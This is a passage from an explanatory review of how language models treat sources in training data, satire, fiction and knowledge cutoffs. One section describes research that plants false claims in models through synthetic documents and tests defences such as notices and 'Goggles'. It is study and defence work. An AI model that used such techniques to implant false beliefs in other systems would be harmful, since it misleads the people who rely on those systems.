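Krasheninnikov and colleagues also gave the model definitions with a third tag that it had never seen. When they asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with the unseen tag than with the reliable one, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it had learned to trust the reliable tag. If the first stage had mainly taught the model to discount the unreliable tag, it should have done better with the unseen tag than with the unreliable one, but there is no obvious reason for it to do better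 than with the reliable one too. The researchers could not explain the result. In a variant that combined the two stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the unseen one.

The mechanism is also uncertain. The researchers found that, after the first stage, training on a definition with the reliable tag moved the weights in a direction closer to the one that would improve the related answers. This could explain the effect, but they do not know what causes the alignment. To test whether the model was checking the source as it answered, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the tag from the model's internal state while it processed a question about an alias. The probe failed, so the model probably did not retrieve the tag at that point. A source may therefore influence what a model uses from its training text even if the model cannot later retrieve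 that source.

Real sources are much less clear-cut than these tags, because websites do not label each sentence with the same string and most publish a mixture of true and false statements. Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only toy datasets, and in most of their experiments they fine-tuned a pretrained model.

### Newspapers, novels and spelling

Models may already have learned such preferences from real text in pretraining. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) looked for them by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on biographies of 1,000 invented people. Each person had two sets of biographies that disagreed on birth date, birthplace, university, subject studied and employer. One set might be written like a newspaper and the other like a novel. Each set contained five differently worded biographies, so neither version appeared more often.

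After training, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the two versions of each fact, each stated in a short, plain sentence. The preference score is the percentage of facts for which the model gave the higher probability to the version from the first style in the pair, so 50% means no preference.

| Styles compared | Preference for the first |
|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% |
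| Scientific report and novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% |
| Good spelling and poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific report and social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media and novel | 50.2% |

The model favoured formal styles over casual ones and had no preference between two formal or two casual styles. The strength of its preference varied widely by type of fact. It favoured the newspaper style over the novel style on 80.1% of birth dates but only 55.0% of employers. It did not favour correctly spelled biographies on the subject a person studied (48.1%), although the misspelled ones contained conspicuous errors such as "hiyer edukashun".

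The test sentences might have favoured newspaper text because they resembled it, so Li and colleagues repeated the test with sentences written like a novel. The preference for newspaper style remained, at 64.8%. Three other models, two of them Chinese models tested in Chinese, also preferred newspapers to social media, with scores from 57.2% to 77.3%. Within the Pythia family, the preference grew with model size.

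Li and colleagues explain these preferences with a consistency hypothesis. In pretraining data, facts in newspapers and scientific reports agree with other texts more often than statements in novels do. The model learns which features of a text are associated with this agreement, and when two new texts conflict, it favours the one with those features.

To test this, they invented two groups of newspapers, A and B, and wrote biographies that each began with an attribution to one of these newspapers. For some people, they added unattributed biographies, most of which agreed with the group A version. For other people, the model saw only two conflicting biographies, one from each group. The model came to favour the group A version for these people, and did so more strongly when a larger majority of the unattributed biographies agreed with group A. When the unattributed biographies were evenly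 split, the model had no preference. It learned a preference even when the groups differed only in whether a newspaper's volume number was below or above 1,000.

Li and colleagues also removed the preference for newspaper style by adding neutral biographies, half of which agreed with the newspaper version and half with the novel version. When nine times as many neutral biographies agreed with the novel version as with the newspaper version, the model favoured novels for people about whom it had seen no neutral biographies.

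These experiments show that agreement can create, erase or reverse a preference, but not that it created the original preference for newspapers. The models also learned facts faster from formal text when nothing contradicted it, which might be because formal writing was more familiar from pretraining. A direct test would be to pretrain models on corpora in which newspapers and novels agreed with other text to different degrees, but Li and colleagues did not attempt this because of the cost.

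### Truthful personas

In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose that a model trained on conflicting versions of a claim chooses between them by inferring what kind of writer it is imitating. Doctors, reference editors and science reporters write about different subjects, but their texts share features such as formality and agreement on certain facts. Joshi and colleagues call such a cluster of writers a persona. They hypothesize that a model learns a truthful and an untruthful persona, infers from the context which one applies, and writes accordingly.

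They tested the idea on TruthfulQA with Alpaca, an early open assistant model. A probe that read the model's internal state after the question, before it began its answer, predicted whether the answer would be truthful. The probe scored about 65% on a measure that combines precision and recall, which is better than guessing but far from reliable.

They then fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to most of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the other 164. An automatic judge rated 39% of the model's answers truthful before the fine-tuning and 74% afterwards. Fine-tuning on untruthful answers lowered the figure to 10%. The questions share little factual content, so the model is unlikely to have learned the test answers from the training. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia did not help, so practice at answering questions does not explain the gain.

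However, the model may have learned TruthfulQA's surface patterns instead, since "no" is often the right answer to its questions. On a separate set of 83 misconceptions, truthful fine-tuning raised the score only from 54% to 59%, each with a margin of error of about ten points. Untruthful fine-tuning lowered it to 31%. The experiment is therefore better evidence of transfer between subjects for a tendency to give false answers than for a tendency to give true ones.

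In a more controlled test, Joshi and colleagues trained small models from scratch on equations from several labelled writers. Each of four arithmetic operations had a correct meaning, such as addition, and an incorrect one, such as subtraction. In one version of the data, two writers were usually right about every operation and a third was usually wrong. Other writers appeared with only three operations. The model predicted that a writer who had been right about those three would also use the fourth correctly.

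In the other version, the three fully observed writers were each right about only two operations, with little overlap. The model then gave the wrong meaning for the same usually truthful writer. Every correct meaning was still in the training data, but no group of writers was consistently right, so the model could not learn that writers who were right about one operation tended to be right about others.

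Probes could recover both the correct and the incorrect answer from these models' internal states, whichever writer the equation came from. The models seem to have computed both answers and then selected one. If large models work similarly, post-training could make them more truthful by changing which answer they select, without teaching them new facts. Joshi and colleagues do not know what features a large model uses to recognise a truthful persona, and they acknowledge that these features may have nothing to do with truth.

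### Source labels in pretraining

A model in pretraining usually has to guess a text's source from the text itself. Developers could instead state the source, since web crawls record the address of every page. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that such a label can help a great deal in an artificial setting. They trained models on biographies of invented people, each of whom appeared 100 times. In some runs, these biographies made up only an eighth of the text. The rest was junk biographies of people drawn from a pool of 100 million, so many that the models had almost no chance of learning about any of them.

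In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, junk text in the training data reduced the number of useful facts that a model of a given size could store by a factor of about 20. When they put a special token at the start of each useful biography, without explaining it to the models, the reduction was only by a factor of 2. With the token and 300 appearances of each person in the training data, the models stored as many facts as they did with 100 appearances and no junk. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that adding addresses such as wikipedia.org to training text would let models learn which sites are rich in knowledge without being told.

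However, the useful biographies were no more accurate than the junk; they were just repeated often enough to learn. By this standard, a myth that appears 100 times is more useful than an accurate account that appears once.

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) tested source labels on real web text. Its method, MeCo, puts the site's address at the start of each document for the first 90% of pretraining, then omits addresses for the last 10% so that the model also works without them. A model with 1.6 billion weights trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests. A model trained normally scored 55.7% with the same number of tokens, and needed 240 billion to match the MeCo model.

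The labels raised the score on TruthfulQA, one of the ten tests, from 35.2% to 38.5%. A difference this size could easily be chance, because each method had a single training run and the benchmark has only about 800 questions.

Adding a web address before the question also changed the model's answers. Without worked examples, the model scored 60.9% on a test of common sense when the questions followed the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, and 53.6% when they followed the address of 4chan. The model had evidently learned to write differently for different sites, as the persona hypothesis predicts.

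It is less clear that the labels made the model absorb more from reliable sites. When Gao and colleagues replaced every address with a random string that was fixed for each site, the average score was still 56.7%. Learned trust could also explain this result, since the tags in the experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues were random too. But topic labels of two or three words, such as "technology leader biography", did almost as well (56.6%), and it is hard to judge a text's accuracy from its topic. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to prioritise useful groups of documents. Alternatively, it may organise what it learns better when it knows which documents belong together, without learning anything about their quality. They did not test which explanation is right.

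Labels can also do harm. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained models on artificial languages with 32 possible grammars. Half of the training sequences had labels that partly or fully specified the grammar. The researchers then gave the models the unlabelled beginning of a sequence and measured how often the models completed it grammatically.

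| Length of the beginning | No labels in training | Three of five labels | All five labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 81.0% | 7.2% | 0% |
| 10 tokens | 83.4% | 88.4% | 74.0% |
| 25 tokens | 81.6% | 87.8% | 83.0% |

Given only five tokens, the models trained with three or five labels could not work out which grammar applied. Higuchi and colleagues explain that a model given the label has less need to learn to infer it from the text. If the same happens with real sources, a model trained with web addresses might be worse at recognising from a short question whether to answer like a reference work or a conspiracy forum. MeCo ends with a period of training without labels, which may reduce this problem. It also improves results on standard tests, so labels need not be harmful overall.

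### Falsehoods that look reliable

In all these experiments, the models responded to features that stand in for truth: agreement with other texts, a formal style, correct spelling, repetition or membership of a group. On most subjects these features correlate with accuracy, so a model that learns them will make fewer mistakes than one that treats all text alike, though some false claims have all of them.

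If a model learns to trust sources that agree with many other texts, it will trust those that repeat a common myth over those that dispute it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories and misunderstandings could mislead a model in this way. Krestnikov's models had the same weakness, in that they did not generally distinguish coherent errors from correct rules. A subculture whose members repeat one another's claims in a similar style could also look like a consistent group of writers.

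Trusted sources can be well written and still contain errors. The made-up name "Brazilian aardvark" appeared in Wikipedia and in British newspapers, which were well written and agreed with each other. The meaningless term "vegetative electron microscopy" appeared in scientific papers. If models absorb more from formal text, they will learn such errors more readily than they would from a forum. They may also discount accurate text that looks unreliable, such as a comment by an experienced mechanic who spells badly.

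Style is probably also becoming a worse guide to reliability as software writes more of the web. Spelling mistakes and clumsy sentences used to suggest that a writer had been careless, but a chatbot can write a false article in the style of a newspaper as easily as a true one. Stylistic preferences that models learned from older text may therefore help them less with newer pages.

A model also cannot use agreement between sources to detect a myth that is the only account of an obscure event. Joshi and colleagues note that, under their hypothesis, a model could not generalise truthfully to contexts for which its training data contain no truthful statements.

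### Sources named in a prompt

A model's prompt can also name sources, for example when retrieval supplies two documents that disagree. The prompt then contains both claims and both names together, whereas in training the model processes the claims at different times, often without a source's name, and their effect remains in its weights. A preference for government documents in a prompt therefore does not show that a model learned more from government websites during training.

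Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, measured source preferences in 13 open-weight models. They took fictional people, buildings and events from an existing dataset and made altered versions that each differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality. They gave each model the original and an altered version as two conflicting tables, attributed the tables to invented sources, and recorded how much this changed the probability of each answer. Across the models, government agencies ranked highest, followed by newspapers, with private individuals and social media accounts last. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

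Repetition easily overturned this order. When the prompt showed a social media account's table twice and a conflicting government table once, all 13 models favoured the social media version. The repetition added no evidence, but it shifted the probabilities by about 30 percentage points on average. Showing identical tables from two different accounts had a similar effect (34 points). Naming both accounts as sources of a single table shifted the probabilities by only about 6 points, so the models responded mainly to the repeated text, not to the number of independent sources.

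Instructing the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Further training worked better. In one small model, further training combined with an instruction to consider credibility reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%.

Models also make poor use of explicit information about reliability. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) tested two models on multiple-choice questions after showing them a predictor's answer and stated accuracy. A predictor that is right 25% of the time on four-choice questions provides no information, and one that is never right is evidence against the answer it gives. Both models moved towards the predictor's answer even in these cases, and moved further when its stated accuracy was 1% than when it was 5%.

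Models do not always favour the sources they say are more credible. Schuster and colleagues asked models which of two sources was more credible, then compared the answers with the models' behaviour when the sources' claims conflicted. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the answers and the behaviour pointed in significantly opposite directions. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes Learn2Discern, a benchmark that distinguishes models that misjudge a news site's reliability from models that judge it correctly but make too little use of that judgement.

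*The SMeL Test* (2025), a media-literacy benchmark on which the models of that time did poorly, suggests that pretraining with information about each document's source might help. Real web addresses would probably work better for this than random strings, although the two did equally well in MeCo. A model that had learned to associate a random string with careful reporting could not apply that association when the newspaper's real name appeared in a prompt.

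## Do satire, jokes and fiction come out as fact?

The same false sentence can appear in a lie, a joke or a novel. Readers use context, such as a newspaper's name, the date 1 April or the word "novel" on a cover, to judge how to take it. A model that picks up the sentence without that context may repeat a joke as fact. This can happen in training, but the best-known cases came from live web search.

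### Glue, rocks and roundabouts

In May 2024, Google began showing AI Overviews, which are answers written by a language model and placed above the ordinary search results, to everyone in the United States. Users soon shared absurd examples, including one that recommended stirring an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into pizza sauce so that the cheese would stick. The apparent source was a joke posted on Reddit 11 years earlier (Fortune, 2024). Another overview claimed that geologists recommend eating at least one small rock a day. That wording comes almost exactly from a 2021 headline in The Onion, a satirical newspaper, according to The A.V. Club's *Google’s AI really is that stupid, feeds people answers from The Onion*.

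Google explained the errors in a blog post, *AI Overviews*. The model behind the overviews works with Google's search ranking and is supposed to show only information that top results support. Hardly anyone had searched for how many rocks to eat, and hardly any serious page discussed it. A company that makes geological software had republished the Onion article on its site, where advice from geologists looked plausible, and the overview linked to that copy. Google blamed the glue advice on sarcastic posts in discussion forums.

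The link and the near-identical wording support Google's account, although Google had an interest in saying that its model had not simply made things up. The model failed to recognise a joke on a page it was given, which could have happened even if its training text had contained no satire.

Google's fixes also fit this account, because they don't require changing what a model has learned. The company limited the use of satire, humour and forum posts in overviews and improved its detection of nonsensical questions. But 9to5Google reported that a search for how much glue to add to pizza later produced the advice again, this time from news articles about the original mistake.

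April Fools' stories can last for years in the same way. In 2020 Ben Black, who runs a community news site in the Welsh town of Cwmbran, wrote that Guinness World Records had recognised the town for having the most roundabouts per square kilometre. He marked the story as a prank that afternoon, but by the next day a larger news site had copied it. Five years later he found the claim in an AI Overview, he told the BBC (*Google AI presented my April Fools' story as real news*). In his screenshot, an article below the overview, from a learner-driver site, repeats the story. The overview almost certainly drew on retrieved pages, and Black could correct only his own.

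Another case from 2025 probably has the same cause. Radio France asked Google's Gemini about Elon Musk's alleged Nazi salute, and Gemini answered that he had had "an erection in his right arm". It had apparently taken a comedian's satirical column as fact, according to The Standard's *AI not a reliable source of news EU media study says*. Press Gazette adds that Gemini cited the satirical segment as its source, although its link led to a video from The Telegraph. The citation suggests that Gemini found the segment through retrieval.

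### A disease that does not exist

It is much less clear how chatbots came to present bixonimania, an eye condition supposedly caused by blue light from screens, as real. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented it to show her students how text from the web ends up in language models. In early 2024 her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that haven't been peer-reviewed) about the disease. By April, Microsoft's Copilot described it as an intriguing and relatively rare condition, and Gemini and ChatGPT also treated it as real, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

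Osmanovic Thunström included many clues that the work was fake. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", his university does not exist, and the acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. One paper stated that it was entirely made up, but a peer-reviewed article still cited the work.

The researcher who invented bixonimania says in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she designed the experiment around Common Crawl, but also that chatbots take in live information from the internet. The earliest answers more likely came from live search, because building an assistant takes months and the models in use in April 2024 had probably finished pretraining before she invented the disease. Later models could have learned about it from a crawl. Asking each chatbot about bixonimania with search switched off would have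 helped to show whether its answers came from training or live search.

### How training could lose the frame

Jokes and fiction may lose the text that identifies them as such before a model trains on them. C4's filters deleted very short lines, so they would have removed a masthead reading "The Onion" or a label reading "Satire" and kept the article below it. Developers also split long works into pieces. If a model trains on stretches of 8,000 tokens, a novel of 130,000 tokens fills about 16 of them, and only one contains the title page.

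The placement of a disclaimer also matters. A model predicts each token from the text before it, so an admission at the end of an April Fools' story can't affect its predictions of the false sentences above.

Even a clear notice at the top of a document may not stop a model from learning a false claim as fact. Suppose a 500-token document begins with a 25-token warning that everything below is false. The other 475 tokens still contribute to the loss, and the model predicts them better if its weights store the claim. The model could learn to expect the claim only after such a warning, or it could simply learn the claim. Both reduce the loss equally if every document on the subject carries the warning, because the model never has to predict a text on that subject without the claim.

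### Implanted facts

Researchers have tested this by planting false claims in training data. In the fullest study, *Believe It or Not*, discussed earlier, they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, an open model with 70 billion weights, on one false claim at a time. For each claim, a language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles, academic papers and textbook passages, that treated the claim as true. The researchers mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

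The 24 claims ranged from plausible to absurd. Some were about events after the model's knowledge cutoff. Others were false but conceivable, such as the claim that the golfer Dustin Johnson had rejected a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022. Subtler technical falsehoods included the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The most blatant falsehoods contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square.

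The researchers tested the depth of the model's belief, their term for whether it used a claim like its other knowledge or merely recited it. One planted claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when they actually use 350°F. The researchers tested how generally the model applied the claim by asking, without mentioning it, for things that depend on the temperature, such as code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget.

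To test robustness, the researchers told the model that its recent training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles. They also had a second model argue against the planted claim over four turns. Finally, they trained probes on the model's internal states for true and false statements and checked how the probes classified the claim.

Most of the claims passed most of these tests. The models applied them in related tasks and usually defended them in argument. Asking another model, Qwen3-32B, to think for longer made little difference. The egregious claims held up less well. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text stating it. A stricter probe distinguished most planted claims from real knowledge, but not the most plausible ones.

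The researchers then repeated the training with a notice at the top of every document, stating that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer version also identified the false parts. Both notices weakened the model's belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on its belief in the more plausible ones. When the researchers asked the model directly whether the documents were trustworthy, it found the notice and recognised that they were false.

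The most likely reason for the difference is what the model already knew. Before the false claims were planted, it had learned the correct law of gravity from many texts, so a notice could help that answer survive. It knew much less about Dustin Johnson's plans, so rejecting the false version would have left it with little to say. This explanation is also supported by the finding that, on most tests, the probability the model gave to the false answer before the training accounted for about 60% of the variation between claims (*r*² near 0.6).

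Signs of authority mattered little. Models learned the claims about equally well whether the documents named real institutions, invented ones or none, although using plain language instead of technical terms weakened the effect on some tests. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that models absorb more from reliable sources, but their models had seen which source was usually right, whereas here every document supported the same claim.

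Only one way of framing the false claims kept the model from accepting any of them. The researchers trained it on conversations instead of documents, and began each with an instruction that described the false account, labelled it false and told the model to pretend that it was true. When they removed the instruction, the model answered truthfully. The conversational format does not explain the result, because conversations with only a notice that the claims were false had helped only with egregious claims. Putting the same instruction at the top of documents worked only partially.

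The researchers suggest that training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. This would fit the persona hypothesis of Joshi and colleagues, but the experiment did not examine the model's internals to check. The instruction also contained the whole false account, so the model could have used it to predict much of each conversation, with less need to store the claim. That cannot be the full explanation, because the longer notice on the documents also summarised the claim and did not work.

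### Changing the training signal

Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, found the same weakness in Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, and proposed a remedy. One of the planted claims, taken from an earlier study, was that the pop star Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Another was about an invented dentist in Portland. Penman trained the model on about 10,000 documents for each of these claims, and briefly on small sets of documents about 24 invented novelists and 50 other invented subjects. The table shows how often the model's answers treated the planted content as false.

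| Training | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents with no notice | 22% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Notices before and after each document | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| Goggles, no notices | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% |

The notices did not work even for the claim about Sheeran, which most people would call egregious. A model with 8 billion weights may have learned too little about the 2024 Olympics for the claim to conflict with much.

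Penman's remedy changes what the model learns from a text without changing the text. For each document, the training algorithm calculates a gradient, a list of small adjustments to the weights. Goggles is a set of small networks that modify these adjustments before the algorithm applies them. To train the Goggles, Penman gave a copy of the model invented documents, told it that they were fictional, and recorded its answers to questions about them. He then tuned the Goggles until a model that trained on the documents through them, without being told that the documents were fictional, gave similar answers. After that, he could use the same Goggles on documents about new subjects.

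A second version taught the model to attribute the documents to a safety test by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. After training on the dentist documents, the model named this source in 79% of the answers in which it rejected the claim, and never did so on neutral questions. A model's weights can therefore store a claim's source as well as the claim, although ordinary training did not seem to achieve this in the experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues.

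Penman tested the method on only one small model, training only a small set of added weights. The model also did not adopt the frame when he trained with smaller adjustments than the Goggles had been tuned for. The larger obstacle for an ordinary corpus is that a developer must already know which documents are fictional. Goggles could stop a model from absorbing The Onion's claims once somebody had identified its articles, but it would not find an unmarked joke among billions of pages.

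### Why novels do less harm

Models can often distinguish fiction from fact, although these experiments might suggest otherwise. Pretraining corpora include a great many novels, film plots and fan stories, yet an assistant asked about Sherlock Holmes will normally call him a fictional detective.

The difference arises partly because half of the training documents in *Believe It or Not* supported a single claim, whereas any one novel is a tiny fraction of a pretraining corpus. But this can't be the main reason, because famous stories appear in a corpus many thousands of times.

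Other texts about the story probably matter more. Encyclopedia articles, reviews and interviews with authors describe Holmes as fictional, so the model repeatedly has to predict "fictional" after his name. The notices in Penman's experiment were attached to the false documents themselves, and his example refers only to "the described achievement", without naming Sheeran. No separate text reported who had really won the race. The longer notices in *Believe It or Not* identified what was false but still failed on plausible claims, which suggests that warnings are a poor substitute for independent texts that give the true account.

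Models may also be better at discounting fiction when its signals are familiar. Novels have a recognisable style, and Li and colleagues found that models give facts in that style less weight than the same facts in newspaper style. A formal warning above a realistic news report is much rarer. In an informal experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, gabeorosan found that models mostly ignored a plain statement that a document was false. Attributing the document to a known fiction writer, or adding a credible expert's denial, made them significantly less likely to accept its claims. This evidence is limited, but it fits with the success of the instruction to pretend, since role play is common in training data.

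Satire has less of this protection because it imitates the style of news. A model can learn from many other pages that The Onion is satirical, but few pages discuss a prank on a local news site. If models do learn jokes as facts, this should happen most with obscure jokes written in a serious style, particularly after other sites have copied them. Nobody seems to have tested this on the satire in a real pretraining corpus.

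Novels may also mislead models about the real world more easily than about their own characters. Reviewers will mention that a detective is invented, but rarely that the author made up a police procedure or the effects of a poison. GPT-3 made this type of error when it answered that all artificial intelligences follow the Three Laws of Robotics.

Training on a lot of fiction can also cause the opposite mistake, in which a model treats a real event as fiction. In 2025 NASA astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams returned to Earth after just over nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days, because their spacecraft had malfunctioned. When the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked Gemini why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini denied that it had happened and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. Yle asked this as part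 of the study reported in EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), in which 22 public broadcasters checked assistants' answers about the news. The Portuguese broadcaster RTP received a very similar answer. EBU and BBC note that it gave no sources, so it may well have come from parametric memory.

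## What happens to a model's answers after its knowledge cutoff?

An outdated page was true when it was written. A model that learned a fact from the page will keep giving the old answer, called a stale answer, unless the user or a search supplies newer information.

The loss of accuracy can be large. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) asked 12 models about medical recommendations that had been withdrawn or reversed, without giving them any documents. The models got nearly everything right when the reversal was years old, but on recent reversals GPT-4o was right 76% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 87%. The two sets of questions covered different topics, so the recent ones may also have been harder for other reasons.

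### The stated cutoff

Developers usually publish a knowledge cutoff for each model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives June 2026 for that model, May 2026 for Claude Opus 5 and January 2026 for Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic lists June 2026 for every model in its newer line-up, which includes Claude Fable 5.2. In December 2026, even these models had no information about the previous five months except what they could look up.

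The dates above are what Anthropic calls reliable knowledge cutoffs, up to which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". The company gives a separate date for the end of the training data. The two dates are the same for Claude Fable 5.1, but for Claude Haiku 4.5 the reliable cutoff is February 2025, while Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* says the training data run to July 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 has therefore seen some text from the five months in between, but Anthropic doesn't vouch for its knowledge of that period.

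One likely reason for such a gap is that people keep writing about an event for years. When a developer collects a corpus, most of the text about the last few months has yet to be written. The training data may include thousands of documents about an election held two years before the cutoff but only a handful about one held in the final month.

### The effective cutoff

The stated cutoff is also a poor guide to how recent a model's knowledge of any particular source is. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) defined a model's effective cutoff for a source as the date of the version that the model matches best, and estimated it without access to the training data. For Wikipedia, they collected a copy of each of the 5,000 most edited articles for every month from April 2016 to April 2023, then measured each model's perplexity on the opening of every copy. A model trained mostly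 on the 2019 wording of an article should predict that wording best, so they took the month with the lowest average perplexity as the effective cutoff.

Some models matched their stated dates. Pythia and two other model families were trained on the Pile, an open corpus from 2020 that includes a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia, and they had their lowest perplexity on article versions from that month. But the RedPajama model, whose corpus includes a 2023 copy of Wikipedia, best matched the articles as they stood in mid-2019.

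To find out why, Cheng and colleagues searched the training corpora for text resembling the 5,000 articles and matched each copy they found to the closest monthly version. In RedPajama, over 80% of the copies dated from before 2023. Most came from Common Crawl, because a new crawl also collects old text that is still online. A crawl from 2023 contained versions of Wikipedia articles going back to 2016.

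Deduplication should have removed many of these copies, but it often failed. Some pairs of documents differed only in spacing or citation numbers, and even exact duplicates survived in one of RedPajama's crawls. The developers of one Falcon model excluded wikipedia.org from its corpus, but the model still matched Wikipedia's wording from around January 2020 because other websites had copied the articles.

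The Pile avoided this problem by including the March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, enough to outweigh the older copies from the web. Cheng and colleagues found an earlier effective cutoff in versions of Pythia trained on a deduplicated Pile, which lacked the extra copies. Repeating a source exposes a model to its mistakes more often, but it can also keep the model's knowledge of that source up to date.

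On New York Times articles, by contrast, perplexity rose in early 2020, when the crawls in the models' training data ended. A newspaper article normally has one version, so there are no older ones to compete with it. The delay mainly affects pages that people keep rewriting, such as encyclopedia articles, and perhaps tax guides and software manuals.

A model may know about events after its effective cutoff. For example, a model that best predicts the 2019 wording of an article about Liverpool may have learned about the city's later history from newspapers. The method also cannot return a date later than its newest copy. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) found a best match of May 2019 for Llama 3.1 8B, whose training data end in December 2023. The Wikipedia copies end in April 2023, which accounts for only eight months of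 the gap.

### Guessing the year

A 2016 news report that calls someone the prime minister will still be in the present tense after that person leaves office. Many pages carry no date, and the training objective treats a sentence from 2016 the same way as one from 2023. A model that learns from both has no direct way to tell which one is current.

A model's weights also don't contain today's date, so unless the software around it puts the date in the prompt, the model has to estimate it from its training text. In one test of this estimate, Van Adrichem and colleagues gave base models the beginning of a sentence, such as "In 2015 there", and compared the probability of past forms ("was", "were") with that of present and future forms ("is", "are", "will"). They took the first year for which the past forms were less probable as the model's current year. Across 13 base models, this year was on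 average within about ten months of the end of the training data.

Second, the researchers asked the models outright what year it was. Base models gave scattered answers. The smaller OLMo 2 model, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gave an average year of 2011 across ten prompts, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After post-training, it answered 2023 every time. When the researchers added 200 to every year in the post-training text, it answered 2223. The year a model states therefore depends heavily on its post-training data, while its choice of tense comes from pretraining.

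Putting a date in the prompt corrects only part of this. One test ran a prompt for every year from 1900 to 2250, each stating the year. A small model that had seen such prompts in post-training repeated the right year 94.6% of the time but shifted its tenses to match in only 1.7% of cases. The most responsive larger model shifted its tenses for 53% of the years. This narrow test of grammar doesn't show how the models would answer questions about the world. Still, a date can't supply the facts that a model is missing. At best, it gives the model a reason to warn the user or to search.

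Van Adrichem and colleagues also asked OLMo 2 models about 18 things that change regularly, such as the host of the latest Summer Olympics or the latest winner of a Nobel Prize. They counted an answer as current if it was right for 2023, when the models' training data end. The base models gave the current answer to only 4% of the prompts. They gave an answer that had once been right to 81%, and one that had never been right to the other 15%. The cutoff alone can't explain the outdated answers, because the training text probably contained many of the newer answers too, and a model that has learned both can still give the old one. Post-training reduced the share of answers that had never been right to 5%, mainly by teaching the models to decline, which they did on 54% of the prompts.

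A model may give the right answer but get the dates wrong. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) checked the dates in models' explanations as well as the answers. In one example, a model correctly named the king of Sweden but got the start of his reign wrong. On average, models gave a right answer with wrong dates in 21.7% of cases.

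### Former office-holders and invented ones

When a fact has changed since the cutoff, a model's wrong answer may not be an outdated one. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) tested six assistant models with 2 to 9 billion weights on 3,511 questions they wrote about 1,342 facts. They took the full list of holders and their dates from Wikidata, a public database. The questions were about who headed a government, coached a team, chaired an organisation or owned something in a given year.

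They divide wrong answers to questions about changed facts into three kinds. Asked who governed Pennsylvania in 2024, Llama 2 named Tom Wolf, who was governor when its training data ended but had since left office. Asked who coached the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, it named Thomas Tuchel, who had left before the cutoff. For the Croatian club NK Lokomotiva, it named Slaven Bilić, who does not appear in the list of the club's coaches. The table shows how many answers of each kind the models gave.

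| Model | Cutoff | Holder at the cutoff | Earlier holder | Name not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | September 2022 | 165 | 190 | 864 |
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 46 | 58 | 395 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 81 | 76 | 332 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | June 2024 | 19 | 18 | 226 |
| Gemma 2 9B | June 2024 | 56 | 71 | 135 |
| Gemma 2 2B | June 2024 | 29 | 41 | 187 |

Only the third column is a direct result of the cutoff. Answers naming an earlier holder were already out of date when training ended, so the model had probably seen the name of at least one successor. The last column is mostly invented answers, which are model errors, and in every model it is larger than the two kinds of stale answer combined. This is probably because many of the questions concern obscure clubs and companies, and because these small models were often wrong even about unchanged facts. Some of the answers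 counted as invented may be real holders missing from Wikidata, or names that the matching software failed to recognise. A larger model asked about a famous office would presumably give more stale answers and fewer invented ones.

The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Newer information would correct an outdated answer like Tom Wolf, but training the model to admit ignorance would be a better general remedy for invented answers like Bilić. Elbadry and colleagues found that a probe could separate answers naming an earlier holder from invented ones, with scores from 0.89 to nearly 1 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. This is plausible because the model has presumably seen the earlier holder linked to the job in training, but not the person named in an invented answer.

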